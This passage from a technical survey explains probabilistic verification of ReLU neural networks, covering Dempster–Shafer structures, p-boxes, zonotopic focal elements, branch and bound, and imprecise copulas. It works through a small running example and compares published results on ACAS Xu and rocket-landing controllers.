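*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) replaces the grid with fitted curves or clusters. The curves can be polynomials, sums of bumps around chosen centres (radial basis functions) or Fourier transforms. Fitting a polynomial by least squares uses a pseudo-inverse directly, but some other methods, such as clustering, involve repeated non-linear fitting.

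In one example, they fit three bell-shaped bumps to 13 weighted points after trying all 286 possible choices of centres. To pass the curve y(x) through a layer that computes 2x + 1, they replace it with y((x − 1)/2). This is correct if the curve gives the weights of separate points. If the curve is a density, the substitution doubles its width without halving its height, so the total mass doubles. The correct formula for a density also divides by 2, or by |det W| for a layer with an invertible weight matrix W. The substitution doesn't work for ReLU, which has no inverse.

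The cluster domains represent many points by a few summaries. K-means clustering keeps the centroid (the mean position) and total weight of each cluster, and the abstract transformer applies the layer to the centroids. In Zhang and Wiklicky's example, two clusters divide a uniformly filled zonotope in half. An affine map always sends centroids to centroids, so the transformed centroids are still the geometric centres of the transformed halves, although Zhang and Wiklicky say they are not.

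A Gaussian mixture also has a covariance matrix Σ for each cluster. An affine layer with weights W changes Σ to WΣWᵀ, which is exact for normally distributed clusters. In the paper's example, this formula increases the variance of the first coordinate from 1/81 to 5/81, but the paper gives 1/81 both before and after the layer.

This second paper uses only affine layers in its examples and contains no experiment on a trained network. ReLU would be harder for both cluster domains. If a cluster has half its weight at −1 and half at 1, its centroid is 0. Applying ReLU to the centroid gives 0, but the true mean after ReLU is 1/2. A Gaussian component that crosses zero presents the same difficulty as in moment matching.

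## Weighted intervals and zonotopes, from numerical programs to ReLU layers

The pseudo-inverse spreads each cell's mass evenly over the cell, so its result can be too high or too low. A sound analysis can start from the same cells and masses without assuming where in each cell the mass lies. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) does this for ReLU networks, using an arithmetic first developed for numerical programs.

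### One variable in four pieces

Suppose x is uniform on [−1, 1]. We cut the range into the intervals [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] and give each a mass of 1/4. This list is a Dempster–Shafer structure, which consists of finitely many sets F₁, …, Fₙ, the focal elements, with masses w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. It stands for every probability measure of the form

μ = w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ,

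where μᵢ can be any probability measure on Fᵢ. The uniform distribution has this form, and so does the distribution that puts 1/4 on the right end of each interval.

The belief in an event A is the mass that must lie in A, and its plausibility is the mass that may lie there:

Bel(A) = Σ wᵢ over all Fᵢ ⊆ A, and Pl(A) = Σ wᵢ over all Fᵢ that meet A.

For every measure the structure represents, the probability of A lies between its belief and its plausibility. For the event x > 0.25, the belief is 1/4 because only the last interval lies inside the event, and the plausibility is 1/2 because the third interval also intersects it. The exact probability is 3/8.

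If we compute both bounds for the event x ≤ t and let t vary, we get two step functions. The cumulative distribution function, F(t) = P(x ≤ t), lies between them. A pair of bounding functions like this is called a probability box, or p-box. At t = 0.2, this one puts F(t) between 1/2 and 3/4, and the true value is 0.6. An analyser can also obtain focal elements from a p-box with smooth bounds by enclosing it between two step functions and reading the elements off the steps.

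Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues point out that turning a structure into a p-box can lose much of its information. Suppose a structure gives mass 1/2 to [0, 3] and 1/2 to [1, 2], so that at least half the mass must lie in [1, 2]. But the p-box allows a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 3, which has no mass in [1, 2].

### Adding two independent variables

Let x and y be independent, with structures (Fᵢ, wᵢ) and (Gⱼ, vⱼ). Then x + y has the structure

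(Fᵢ + Gⱼ, wᵢvⱼ) for all i and j,

where Fᵢ + Gⱼ is the usual interval sum. To prove that this is sound, we split both distributions into their parts. The joint distribution is the sum of the measures wᵢvⱼ(μᵢ ⊗ νⱼ). Each μᵢ ⊗ νⱼ has all its mass on the rectangle Fᵢ × Gⱼ, and addition sends that rectangle into Fᵢ + Gⱼ. The same argument works for multiplication or any other operation with a sound interval transformer.

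In the running example, s1 = x1 + x2. Cutting both inputs into four pieces gives 16 pairs, and merging equal intervals leaves seven:

| Interval for s1 | Mass |
|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | 1/16 |
| [−1.5, −0.5] | 2/16 |
| [−1, 0] | 3/16 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 4/16 |
| [0, 1] | 3/16 |
| [0.5, 1.5] | 2/16 |
| [1, 2] | 1/16 |

Single points have probability 0 for uniform inputs, so we can ignore the interval endpoints. The last interval then lies inside the event s1 > 1, and the one before it partly overlaps the event. The probability of the event is therefore between 1/16 and 3/16, and its exact value is 2/16.

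Adding two structures with n focal elements each gives a structure with n² focal elements. Implementations therefore usually merge intervals to limit this number, as Monniaux's analyser does.

### Two earlier domains in the same form

A Cousot–Monerau law that puts its weight on finitely many intervals is a Dempster–Shafer structure. Their lower bound, ν(↓Q), adds up the weights of all intervals inside Q, so it is Bel(Q). Their upper bound, 1 − ν(↓Qᶜ), leaves out only the weights of intervals entirely outside Q, so it is Pl(Q).

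The weights in Monniaux's lists are only upper bounds, so a list is a Dempster–Shafer structure only when the bounds also add up to 1 and the measure is a probability measure. Each set then carries exactly the mass that its bound allows, and the analysis gets a lower bound without further computation.

The earlier list of four boxes for the running example meets both conditions, but its lower bound on P(y > 1) is 0 because no box has an output interval entirely above 1. For bounds that add up to more than 1, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use interval belief structures, which give each focal element a range of possible masses.

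### Noise symbols that carry distributions

Arithmetic on interval structures inherits the x − x problem. In the running example, s1 + s2 equals 2·x1 and lies in [−2, 2]. But adding their interval structures gives intervals that extend from −4 to 4, because neither structure records that s1 and s2 both contain x1.

Bouissou, Goubault, Goubault-Larrecq and Putot (2012), in *A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic*, solve this by combining p-boxes with the affine forms that define zonotopes. Each noise symbol now has a distribution, described by a Dempster–Shafer structure on [−1, 1]. With x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂,

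s1 + s2 = (ε₁ + ε₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂) = 2ε₁.

The symbol ε₂ cancels before the analyser adds any structures. The result is four intervals of length 1, each with mass 1/4, which together cover exactly [−2, 2]. This arithmetic is also often faster, because most steps change only the coefficients and the analyser adds structures only when it needs the distribution of a variable.

A non-linear operation still needs a new noise symbol for its approximation error. The error depends on the inputs in a complicated way, so the analysis can usually determine its range but not its distribution.

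In 2013, Adjé and colleagues extended this arithmetic to an analysis of whole programs with imprecisely known inputs and proved it sound. Their sensor reading, which is uniform on [−A, A] for an unknown A of at most 0.2, shows how such an input fits into a structure. Four focal elements of mass 1/4 are enough:

[−0.2, 0], [−0.1, 0], [0, 0.1] and [0, 0.2].

Whatever A is, the lowest quarter of the readings lies between −A and −A/2, so it is in the first interval. The other three quarters fit into the remaining intervals in the same way. The structure can be used to prove that the reading is within 0.1 of zero with probability at least 1/2, and the probability is exactly 1/2 if A is 0.2. In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda say this 2013 work inspired one of their network analyses.

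### Three analyses of a ReLU network

Goubault and Putot start with a ReLU network, a p-box for each input, and a property Hy ≤ w, which is a list of linear inequalities on the outputs. They compare three analyses for bounding the probability that the outputs satisfy all of these inequalities.

The simplest analyser keeps one interval structure per neuron. To pass through a layer, it multiplies the structures by the weights, adds the results and the bias, and applies ReLU to both ends of each focal element, leaving the masses unchanged. In the running example, h1 is 0 with mass 6/16, and the remaining mass lies in [0, 0.5], [0, 1], [0.5, 1.5] and [1, 2], with masses 4/16, 3/16, 2/16 and 1/16 respectively. The structure for h2 is the same. But h1 and h2 both depend on x1 and x2, so the analyser can't multiply their masses when it adds the two structures. If it allows for every possible dependence,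 it can only place P(y > 1) between 1/16 and 3/4.

The next analysis uses a probabilistic zonotope. Like a classical analysis, it passes a single zonotope for the whole input range through the network, but it also attaches the input distributions to the input symbols. Where a neuron's input can have either sign, the analysis replaces ReLU with the parallelogram from the first section. The parallelogram adds a noise symbol whose distribution is unknown, so the analysis gives that symbol the single focal element [−1, 1] with mass 1.

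The earlier zonotope for the running example was y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, where ε₃ and ε₄ come from the two ReLUs, so we know only that y lies between ε₁ and ε₁ + 2. Since ε₁ is uniform on [−1, 1], the lower limit never exceeds 1, while the upper limit almost always does. The analysis therefore returns the trivial range [0, 1] for P(y > 1). Dividing the inputs more finely doesn't help, because the ReLU relaxation still covers the whole input range.

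Goubault and Putot's main proposal is to use zonotopes as the focal elements themselves:

1. Cut each input into intervals, as before.
2. Form a box from every combination of intervals, one per input. Its mass is the product of their masses, which requires independent inputs.
3. Treat each box as a zonotope and pass it through all the layers separately, keeping its mass unchanged.

Each zonotope describes a whole layer, so the analysis never has to add the distributions of dependent neurons. Each zonotope also gets its own ReLU relaxation, based on its range. If a neuron's input has the same sign throughout a small zonotope, the relaxation is exact for that neuron. The number of focal elements stays the same across layers, and their analyses can run in parallel because they don't affect one another.

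To check a property Hy ≤ w, the analyser applies H as one more affine layer and computes the range of each row. The zonotope's mass counts toward the lower bound if every upper end is at most the corresponding entry of w, and toward the upper bound if every lower end is at most that entry. The upper bound can overcount when there are several inequalities, because a zonotope may contain points that satisfy each inequality separately but no point that satisfies all of them.

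### Sixteen cells in the running example

Cutting both inputs of the running example into four open intervals of length 0.5 gives 16 cells of mass 1/16. In the eight cells with x1 < 0, both interval analysis and zonotopes prove that y ≤ 1. The other eight form four pairs, because changing the sign of x2 swaps h1 and h2 and leaves y the same. The table shows one cell from each pair:

| x1 | x2 | True range of y | Intervals | Zonotope |
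|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) | (1, 2) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2.5) | (1, 2.25) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.25) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |

Intervals prove y > 1 only for the cells in the second row and cannot rule it out for any of the eight cells, so P(y > 1) is between 2/16 = 0.125 and 8/16 = 0.5. Zonotopes also prove y > 1 for the first row, which raises the lower bound to 4/16 = 0.25 but leaves the upper bound at 0.5. The exact probability is 0.3125.

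In the first row, x1 = 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ and x2 = 0.25 + 0.25ε₂. Both s1 and s2 are positive throughout the cell, so ReLU changes nothing:

y = (1 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂) + (0.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂) = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁.

The ε₂ terms cancel, so y lies between 1 and 2. Interval analysis gets a lower limit of 0.5 because it adds the lowest values of h1 and h2, even though these occur at opposite ends of the range of x2.

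The relaxation causes a loss in the third row. There s2 = 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the parallelogram has slope 1/2 and adds a new symbol:

h2 = 0.125 + 0.125ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃.

Adding h1 = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ gives y = 0.625 + 0.375ε₁ + 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃, which can be as high as 1.25, but the true value of y never exceeds 1 in this cell. The analysis therefore counts the cell and its mirror image toward the upper bound unnecessarily. With exact ranges for all 16 cells, the upper bound would be 6/16 = 0.375.

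Halving the side of each cell gives 64 cells. The zonotope bounds on the probability are then 18/64 and 24/64, or about 0.281 and 0.375, and the interval bounds are 14/64 and 26/64, or about 0.219 and 0.406. The relaxation now affects only the cells along the two diagonals, and its error in each of them has also halved.

### A small test with a known answer

Goubault and Putot's small test network has the same hidden layer as the running example, with the two neurons in the opposite order. One of its outputs is y = h1 + h2 again, but x1 now ranges over [−2, 2]. They bound the probability that y is at least 2. A short calculation shows that this happens exactly when x1 ≥ 1, so for uniform inputs the probability is 1/4. The three analyses return these ranges:

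| Intervals per input | One structure per neuron | Probabilistic zonotope | Zonotopic structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.76 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0 to 0.751 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

Only the zonotopic structure converges to the exact value. With one structure per neuron, the range approaches 1/16 to 1/2. These are the best possible bounds given the exact distributions of h1 and h2 but not how the two depend on each other. The probabilistic zonotope approaches 0 to 3/4, because the ReLU errors are still unknown. With 1,000 intervals per input, the zonotopic analysis handles a million zonotopes and takes 3 seconds, while the other two take 2.4 and 1.2 seconds.

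One result for normally distributed inputs looks wrong. The test also bounds the probability that h1 and h2 differ by at least 2 in a given direction. Within the input ranges, this can happen only if x2 is exactly 1, so the probability is 0 for any continuous distribution. But for normal inputs limited to these ranges, the reported bounds are 0.00006 and 0.00011. Moving the tails of each normal distribution to the ends of its range, instead of cutting them off, gives a probability of about 0.00009, which lies within those bounds. The guarantee therefore seems to hold for inputs with extra mass at the ends of their ranges, but not for truncated normal inputs.

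### Aircraft and rocket controllers

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs that score the possible manoeuvres. Goubault and Putot tested nine of these networks on a standard property called property 2. It concerns the probability that the first score is the highest, which is unwanted. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and each range extends three standard deviations either side of the mean. Goubault and Putot cut the five ranges into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which gives 600,000 zonotopes.

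They compare their method with ProbStar, which Tran, Choi and colleagues presented in *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars* (2023). ProbStar represents sets as polytopes with a normal distribution. In its exact setting, it splits a polytope in two wherever a ReLU's input changes sign, so it needs no relaxation. It then estimates the probability of the final polytopes numerically, without a guarantee. To save time, it can drop branches with a probability below 10⁻⁵ and then returns a range.

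Li and colleagues tested their probabilistic hulls, regions of the input space that are entirely safe or unsafe, on the same nine networks. They report the probability of a safe output, which the table converts into the probability of the unwanted one:

| Network | Zonotopic structure | ProbStar, dropping branches | ProbStar, all branches | Probabilistic hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.000–0.020 (46 s) | 0.000–0.053 (207 s) | 0.000 (1,424 s) | 0.000–0.015 (47 s) |
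| 2-2 | 0.004–0.081 (48 s) | 0.020–0.094 (299 s) | 0.035 (2,103 s) | 0.008–0.076 (241 s) |
| 2-9 | 0.000–0.077 (51 s) | 0.000–0.107 (505 s) | 0.001 (4,561 s) | 0.000–0.046 (249 s) |
| 3-1 | 0.017–0.088 (44 s) | 0.031–0.073 (203 s) | 0.045 (1,086 s) | 0.028–0.077 (190 s) |
| 3-6 | 0.017–0.111 (52 s) | 0.021–0.107 (452 s) | 0.034 (5,224 s) | 0.018–0.085 (360 s) |
| 3-7 | 0.000–0.136 (44 s) | 0.002–0.075 (331 s) | 0.004 (2,598 s) | 0.000–0.076 (386 s) |
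| 4-1 | 0.000–0.054 (41 s) | 0.001–0.072 (305 s) | 0.002 (1,871 s) | 0.000–0.038 (155 s) |
| 4-7 | 0.013–0.106 (44 s) | 0.021–0.108 (419 s) | 0.041 (3,408 s) | 0.021–0.087 (382 s) |
| 5-3 | 0.000–0.039 (40 s) | 0.000–0.033 (140 s) | 0.000 (419 s) | 0.000–0.027 (81 s) |

The zonotopic analysis took between a tenth and a third as long as ProbStar's faster setting. Its range was narrower on three networks and wider on six. The ProbStar times come from Tran and colleagues, who used up to eight processor cores and a slightly more powerful computer, so the difference in speed would probably be larger on equal hardware.

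Probabilistic hulls gave narrower ranges than the zonotopic analysis on all nine networks. They took about as long on network 1-6 and up to nine times as long on the others, even with a graphics processor. Neither group ran the other's tool, so the times are only roughly comparable.

The two groups also treat the tails of the input distributions differently. ProbStar's upper bounds are about 0.0134 higher in Li and colleagues' results than in Goubault and Putot's, which is the probability that at least one of five normal inputs is more than three standard deviations from its mean. The hull results appear to include these tails too, since none of their ranges is narrower than 0.0134. Their advantage in precision would probably be larger on truncated inputs.

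Many of the zonotopic upper bounds are far above the ProbStar estimates. For network 3-7, the bound is 0.136 and the estimate is 0.004. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) also describes the earlier method as conservative.

But ProbStar's estimates aren't fully reliable either. On two other ACAS Xu properties, the zonotopic analysis proved in about 0.2 seconds that the probability is exactly 1. ProbStar gave ranges of 0.9801 to 0.9804 for one and 0.9796 to 0.98 for the other, while its supposedly exact setting returned 0.9769 and 0.9892, both outside the corresponding ranges.

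A controller for landing a rocket has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Here Goubault and Putot bounded the probability that the network fails to correct a tilt, for two networks and two directions of tilt:

| Network and property | Zonotopic upper bound | ProbStar upper bound, dropping branches |
|---|---|---|
| Network 0, right tilt | 0.034 (78 s) | 0.067 (1,159 s) |
| Network 0, left tilt | 0.014 (84 s) | 0.105 (2,216 s) |
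| Network 1, right tilt | 0.020 (81 s) | 0.054 (1,230 s) |
| Network 1, left tilt | 0.0006 (69 s) | 0.016 (449 s) |

The zonotopic analysis was faster and more precise in all four cases. The published list of subdivisions has 11 entries, but the network has nine inputs, so it isn't clear how many zonotopes the analysis used.

Li and colleagues used the same controller but ignored regions with a probability below 10⁻³, whereas the ProbStar runs in the table used a cut-off of 10⁻⁵. Their ranges were 0.08 to 0.65 wide and took 13 to 34 seconds to compute. With a cut-off of 10⁻³, ProbStar's ranges were 0.36 to 0.83 wide. The hulls did better than ProbStar here, but these results don't show how the hulls compare with zonotopes.

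### Cutting only the undecided cells

A regular grid wastes work on cells that are already decided. In the running example with 16 cells, zonotopes prove y ≤ 1 in eight cells and y > 1 in four, leaving four undecided. Splitting each of these into four smaller cells gives 28 cells in total and the same bounds as the full grid of 64.

Branch and bound repeats this step until the range is narrow enough. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) starts with one box for the entire input space. In each round, the algorithm selects a batch of undecided boxes, for example those with the highest probability, and bounds the network's output on each. It adds the mass of every box that satisfies the property to the lower bound and subtracts the mass of every box that violates it from the upper bound. It then splits the remaining boxes in the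 batch. At every stage, the boxes and their masses form a Dempster–Shafer structure on the input space, and the lower and upper bounds are the belief and plausibility established so far.

They prove that the bounds converge to the true probability for one version of the algorithm if the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs has probability 0. Convergence may be slow. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. They leave rounding errors in the computed probabilities for later work.

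On a different ACAS Xu task, which measures robustness, their algorithm took 18 seconds on average, while the older tool SpaceScanner took 33 minutes. On property 2, Li and colleagues report that branch and bound exceeded their two-hour limit on all nine networks, but they tested a basic version that always cuts the longest side of a box. Boetius and colleagues got better results in practice by estimating which cut would improve the bounds most, so the timeouts don't show how their best version would perform.

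Goubault and Putot also tried a simple adaptive refinement that starts with one interval per input and uses a sensitivity analysis to decide which input to cut more finely. On network 1-6, it reached a range of 0 to 0.028 in 112 seconds. Their manual choice of cuts gave 0 to 0.020 in 46 seconds, not counting the time spent choosing. Each cut still divides one input across the whole input space, whereas branch and bound can cut a single box. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits on the inputs of hidden neurons, which separates the cases where a ReLU is active from those where it is not.

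These adaptive methods need the probability of every new box, so the input distribution must be fully known. Li and colleagues consider only normal inputs. Boetius and colleagues allow many other distributions but exclude multivariate normal distributions with correlated inputs, because the exact probability of a box is then hard to compute. Goubault and Putot's zonotopic structures require independent inputs, but they need only a p-box for each input, not its exact distribution.

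The 16-cell calculation uses only the mass of each interval, so its result, [0.25, 0.5], holds for all independent inputs that put 1/4 of their mass in each of the four open intervals. With exact output ranges, the result would be [0.25, 0.375]. Cutting the cells further can't narrow this range, because some of these input distributions give a probability of 0.25 and others give 0.375.

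## Dependence between neurons and imprecise copulas

An analyser that keeps one distribution per neuron, instead of using zonotopes, must account for how the neurons depend on each other when the next layer adds their outputs. Neurons in the same layer share inputs, so the easiest assumption, that they are independent, is usually wrong.

### What goes wrong under independence

In the running example, h1 and h2 have the same distribution. Each is 0 with probability 1/2 and has density (2 − t)/4 for t between 0 and 2. Suppose an analyser knows this exactly and assumes that the two are independent. The probability that y exceeds 1 then has two parts:

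| Case | Assuming independence | True value |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron is 0, the other exceeds 1 | 16/128 | 16/128 |
| Both are positive and their sum exceeds 1 | 21/128 | 24/128 |
| Total | 37/128 ≈ 0.289 | 40/128 = 0.3125 |

The error is entirely in the second row. When both neurons are positive, their sum is 2·x1, which never exceeds 2. Assuming independence allows both to be close to 2 at once, which gives the impossible event y > 2 a probability of 1/24. The assumption therefore makes one probability too low and another too high, so a safety margin in one direction cannot correct the error.

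If a specification allowed y > 1 with probability at most 0.3, this analyser would "prove" that the network meets it, although it doesn't. Better distributions for the individual neurons wouldn't help, since these are already exact. With interval structures, a coarse analysis can hide the error by returning a range wide enough to include the true value, 40/128. As the intervals get finer, the range narrows towards 37/128 and eventually excludes the true value.

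Checking for correlation before the ReLU wouldn't reveal the problem either. The covariance of s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2 is the variance of x1 minus that of x2, which is 0, but s1 and s2 can't both be close to 2.

### Bounds for any dependence

Suppose we know only that event A has probability a and event B has probability b. The Fréchet bounds hold however the two events depend on each other:

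max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b),
max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller event. It also can't be smaller than a + b − 1, because the two events together can cover a probability of at most 1. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces the first line back to George Boole in 1854. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about the dependence.

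In the running example, each hidden neuron exceeds 1/2 with probability 9/32. The bounds on the probability that both exceed 1/2 are 0 and 9/32, and the true value is 1/16.

The same rules give bounds for the sum. If y exceeds 1, at least one neuron must exceed 1/2, so P(y > 1) is at most 9/32 + 9/32 = 9/16. If either neuron exceeds 1, so does y, which gives a lower bound of 1/8. The range [0.125, 0.5625] is sound and is the tightest possible given only the distributions of h1 and h2. For example, P(y > 1) equals the lower bound if the two neurons always exceed 1 together and at most one of them is positive the rest of the time. Andrey Kolmogorov had asked how far the distribution of a sum can vary when only the distributions of its terms are known, and Makarov published bounds in 1981.

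With more events, the lower bound quickly becomes useless. Suppose each neuron in a layer stays within some limit with probability 0.99, and we want the probability that all of them do:

| Neurons | Fréchet lower bound | If independent | Fréchet upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |

Ferson and colleagues nevertheless recommend making no assumption about dependence unless there is evidence for one. In their main example, a pressure tank ruptures if certain combinations of six components fail. Assuming independent failures gives a rupture probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per use. Without any assumption about dependence, the range is 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the risk could be four times as high.

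Partial knowledge of the dependence can narrow such ranges. If two events with probabilities a and b can only be positively dependent, perhaps because the components share a repair history, the lower bound on the probability that both occur rises from max(0, a + b − 1) to ab.

### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

If the probabilities of two events are known, a single number, the probability that both occur, completely describes their dependence. Describing the dependence between two random variables requires a function, called a copula. For quantile levels u and v, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first variable is in the lowest fraction u of its distribution and the second is in the lowest fraction v of its own.

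Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be split up in this way:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F_X(x), F_Y(y)),

where F_X and F_Y are the cumulative distribution functions of the two variables. Conversely, one can combine any copula with any two individual distributions to get a valid joint distribution. An analyst can therefore specify the dependence separately.

Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv. The Fréchet bounds become two extreme copulas, W(u, v) = max(0, u + v − 1) and M(u, v) = min(u, v), and every copula lies between them. Under M, the variables rise together, and under W, one always falls as the other rises.

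The hidden neurons of the running example don't fit any of these three patterns throughout. Each neuron is 0 with probability 1/2, and both are 0 with probability 1/4, as under independence. Each is at most 1 with probability 7/8, and both are at most 1 with probability 3/4. This equals W(7/8, 7/8), the lowest value any copula allows, while independence would give 49/64.

An analyser with focal elements needs the probability of a cell, in which each variable lies in a particular focal element. If the levels of the first variable run from u₁ to u₂ in that cell and those of the second from v₁ to v₂, the cell's mass is

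C(u₂, v₂) − C(u₁, v₂) − C(u₂, v₁) + C(u₁, v₁).

This formula replaces the product of masses that applies to independent variables. *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs* (Gray, Forets and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyse physical systems whose starting state is uncertain. In one example, one variable has five equally likely focal elements and the other has three, so under independence each of the 15 cells would have a mass of 0.067. With a strongly negative dependence (a Gaussian copula with correlation −0.8), the mass is 0.167 in the cell that pairs the lowest fifth with the highest third and 0.002 in the cell that pairs the lowest fifth with the lowest third.

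### Ranges for the masses and for the copula

Gray and colleagues assume that the copula is known exactly. In June 2026, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues published a method for networks that doesn't require an exact copula. It describes each input by an interval belief structure, in which each focal element has a range of possible masses. It describes the dependence by an imprecise copula, which is a lower envelope Q̲ and an upper envelope Q̄ with the true copula between them. If nothing is known about the dependence, the Fréchet bounds can serve as the envelopes.

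The method allows the envelopes to be quasi-copulas, which satisfy weaker rules than copulas, because the lower Fréchet bound isn't always a copula. With three variables, for example, the bound is max(0, u + v + w − 2), which isn't a copula because three variables can't each move opposite to both of the others. The corner formula would give a mass of −1/2 to the cell in which all three are in their upper halves.

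We now assume that we know much less about the inputs to the first layer of the running example. Each input has two focal elements, [−1, 0) and [0, 1]. For x2, both focal elements have mass 1/2. For x1, each has a mass between 0.4 and 0.6. The inputs are either independent or positively dependent, so we use uv and min(u, v) as the lower and upper envelopes.

The analyser first bounds the mass of each cell. The boundary between the focal elements of x2 is at level 0.5, but the boundary for x1 can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so the size of each cell's rectangle of levels is uncertain. For the lower bound, the analyser uses the smallest possible rectangle, with Q̲ at the corners that have a plus sign in the formula and Q̄ at those with a minus sign. For the upper bound, it uses the largest possible rectangle and swaps the envelopes. If a lower bound is negative, the analyser can replace it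 with 0.

Only one corner of the cell where both inputs are negative contributes to the cell's mass, since a copula is 0 whenever one of its levels is 0. The mass is at least 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2 and at most min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5. For the cell where x1 is negative and x2 is not, the mass is at least 0.4 − min(0.4, 0.5) = 0 and at most 0.6 − 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3.

The analyser then applies interval arithmetic to each cell:

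| x1 | x2 | Mass | s1 = x1 + x2 | s2 = x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0) | [−1, 0) | 0.2 to 0.5 | [−2, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| [−1, 0) | [0, 1] | 0 to 0.3 | [−1, 1) | [−2, 0) |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0) | 0 to 0.3 | [−1, 1) | (0, 2] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.2 to 0.5 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |

The sum s1 is certainly at least 0 in the last row and certainly negative in the first, so P(s1 ≥ 0) is between 0.2 and 0.8. The analyser can also tighten the masses using the fact that they add up to 1, but here that changes nothing.

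### Passing the dependence to the next layer

The next layer also needs the dependence between s1 and s2. The analyser keeps an index that records which focal elements of s1 and s2 each input cell leads to. To find the new envelopes at a given pair of levels, it collects the set I of all cells that lead to focal elements at or below both levels. If cell J has a mass between m̲(J) and m̄(J), the new envelopes are

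Q̲ = max(Σ m̲(J) over J in I, 1 − Σ m̄(J) over J not in I),
Q̄ = min(Σ m̄(J) over J in I, 1 − Σ m̲(J) over J not in I).

These bounds are sound, but they can be looser than necessary. The first two rows of the table are the cells in which neither s1 nor s2 is in its highest interval. The formulas put their total mass between 0.2 and 0.8. But these rows cover exactly the case x1 < 0, whose mass we assumed to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The formulas give a wider range because they bound each cell separately and then add the bounds.

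This also loses some information about which values the neurons can take together. No row of the table has both s1 and s2 in their highest intervals, so that combination is impossible. But the next layer receives only the envelopes, which allow the combination a mass of up to 0.3. With exact masses and an exact copula, the corner formula would return 0.

### Why ReLU is harder than a sigmoid

For a strictly increasing activation function, such as a sigmoid, the analyser applies the function to both ends of every focal element and keeps the masses. The function preserves the order of the values, so the quantile levels and the copula do not change.

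ReLU creates an atom at 0, where the cumulative distribution function of h1 jumps from 0 to 1/2. Sklar's theorem determines the copula only at levels that the distribution functions take, so the copula is undetermined for levels of h1 between 0 and 1/2. If the masses are imprecise, the size of the atom is uncertain, and so is the upper end of this undetermined range.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues therefore merge all focal elements that start at or below 0 into a single one, which runs from 0 to the highest upper end among them. This way, the analyser never has to evaluate the copula at an undetermined level.

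The merger can lose a lot of information. With four intervals per input and independent uniform inputs, s1 has the seven focal elements listed in the previous section. The merger replaces the five that start at or below 0 with the single element [0, 1], which has mass 13/16. Applying ReLU to each element separately would guarantee that h1 is at most 1/2 with probability at least 10/16, but after the merger this lower bound drops to 0.

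This loss also widens the bounds on P(y > 1). Without merging, exact copula masses would put P(y > 1) between 1/8 and 1/2, the same range that interval analysis of the 16 input cells gives. After merging, each neuron's lowest element is [0, 1], and two such elements add up to [0, 2]. The analyser can no longer rule out y > 1 for any combination of elements, so the upper bound on P(y > 1) rises to 1. Finer intervals make the merged element shorter and reduce the loss.

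### Tests with an exact copula

The imprecise method has no implementation yet, but Goubault and colleagues had already implemented a version that requires an exact copula. In January 2026, they presented results for the small test network from the previous section, where the correct probability for uniform inputs is 1/4. The computed range for this probability was 0.2 to 0.35 with 10 intervals per input and 0.248 to 0.252 with 1,000. Separate structures without a copula never gave a range much narrower than 1/16 to 1/2, so tracking the dependence removed almost all of the remaining uncertainty.

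Normally distributed inputs were harder. With 10 intervals per input, the copula method returned a range of 0–0.98, while separate structures returned 0–0.27. The ReLU merger is a likely reason, since it is most damaging when intervals are wide. With 1,000 intervals, the copula method's range narrowed to 0.064–0.093, but zonotopic focal elements gave 0.066–0.067 in less than half the time.

Goubault and colleagues also applied the method to networks with up to eight layers that imitate the braking decisions of the European Train Control System. These networks use sigmoids, so the analysis needs no merger.

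### The cost of keeping every combination

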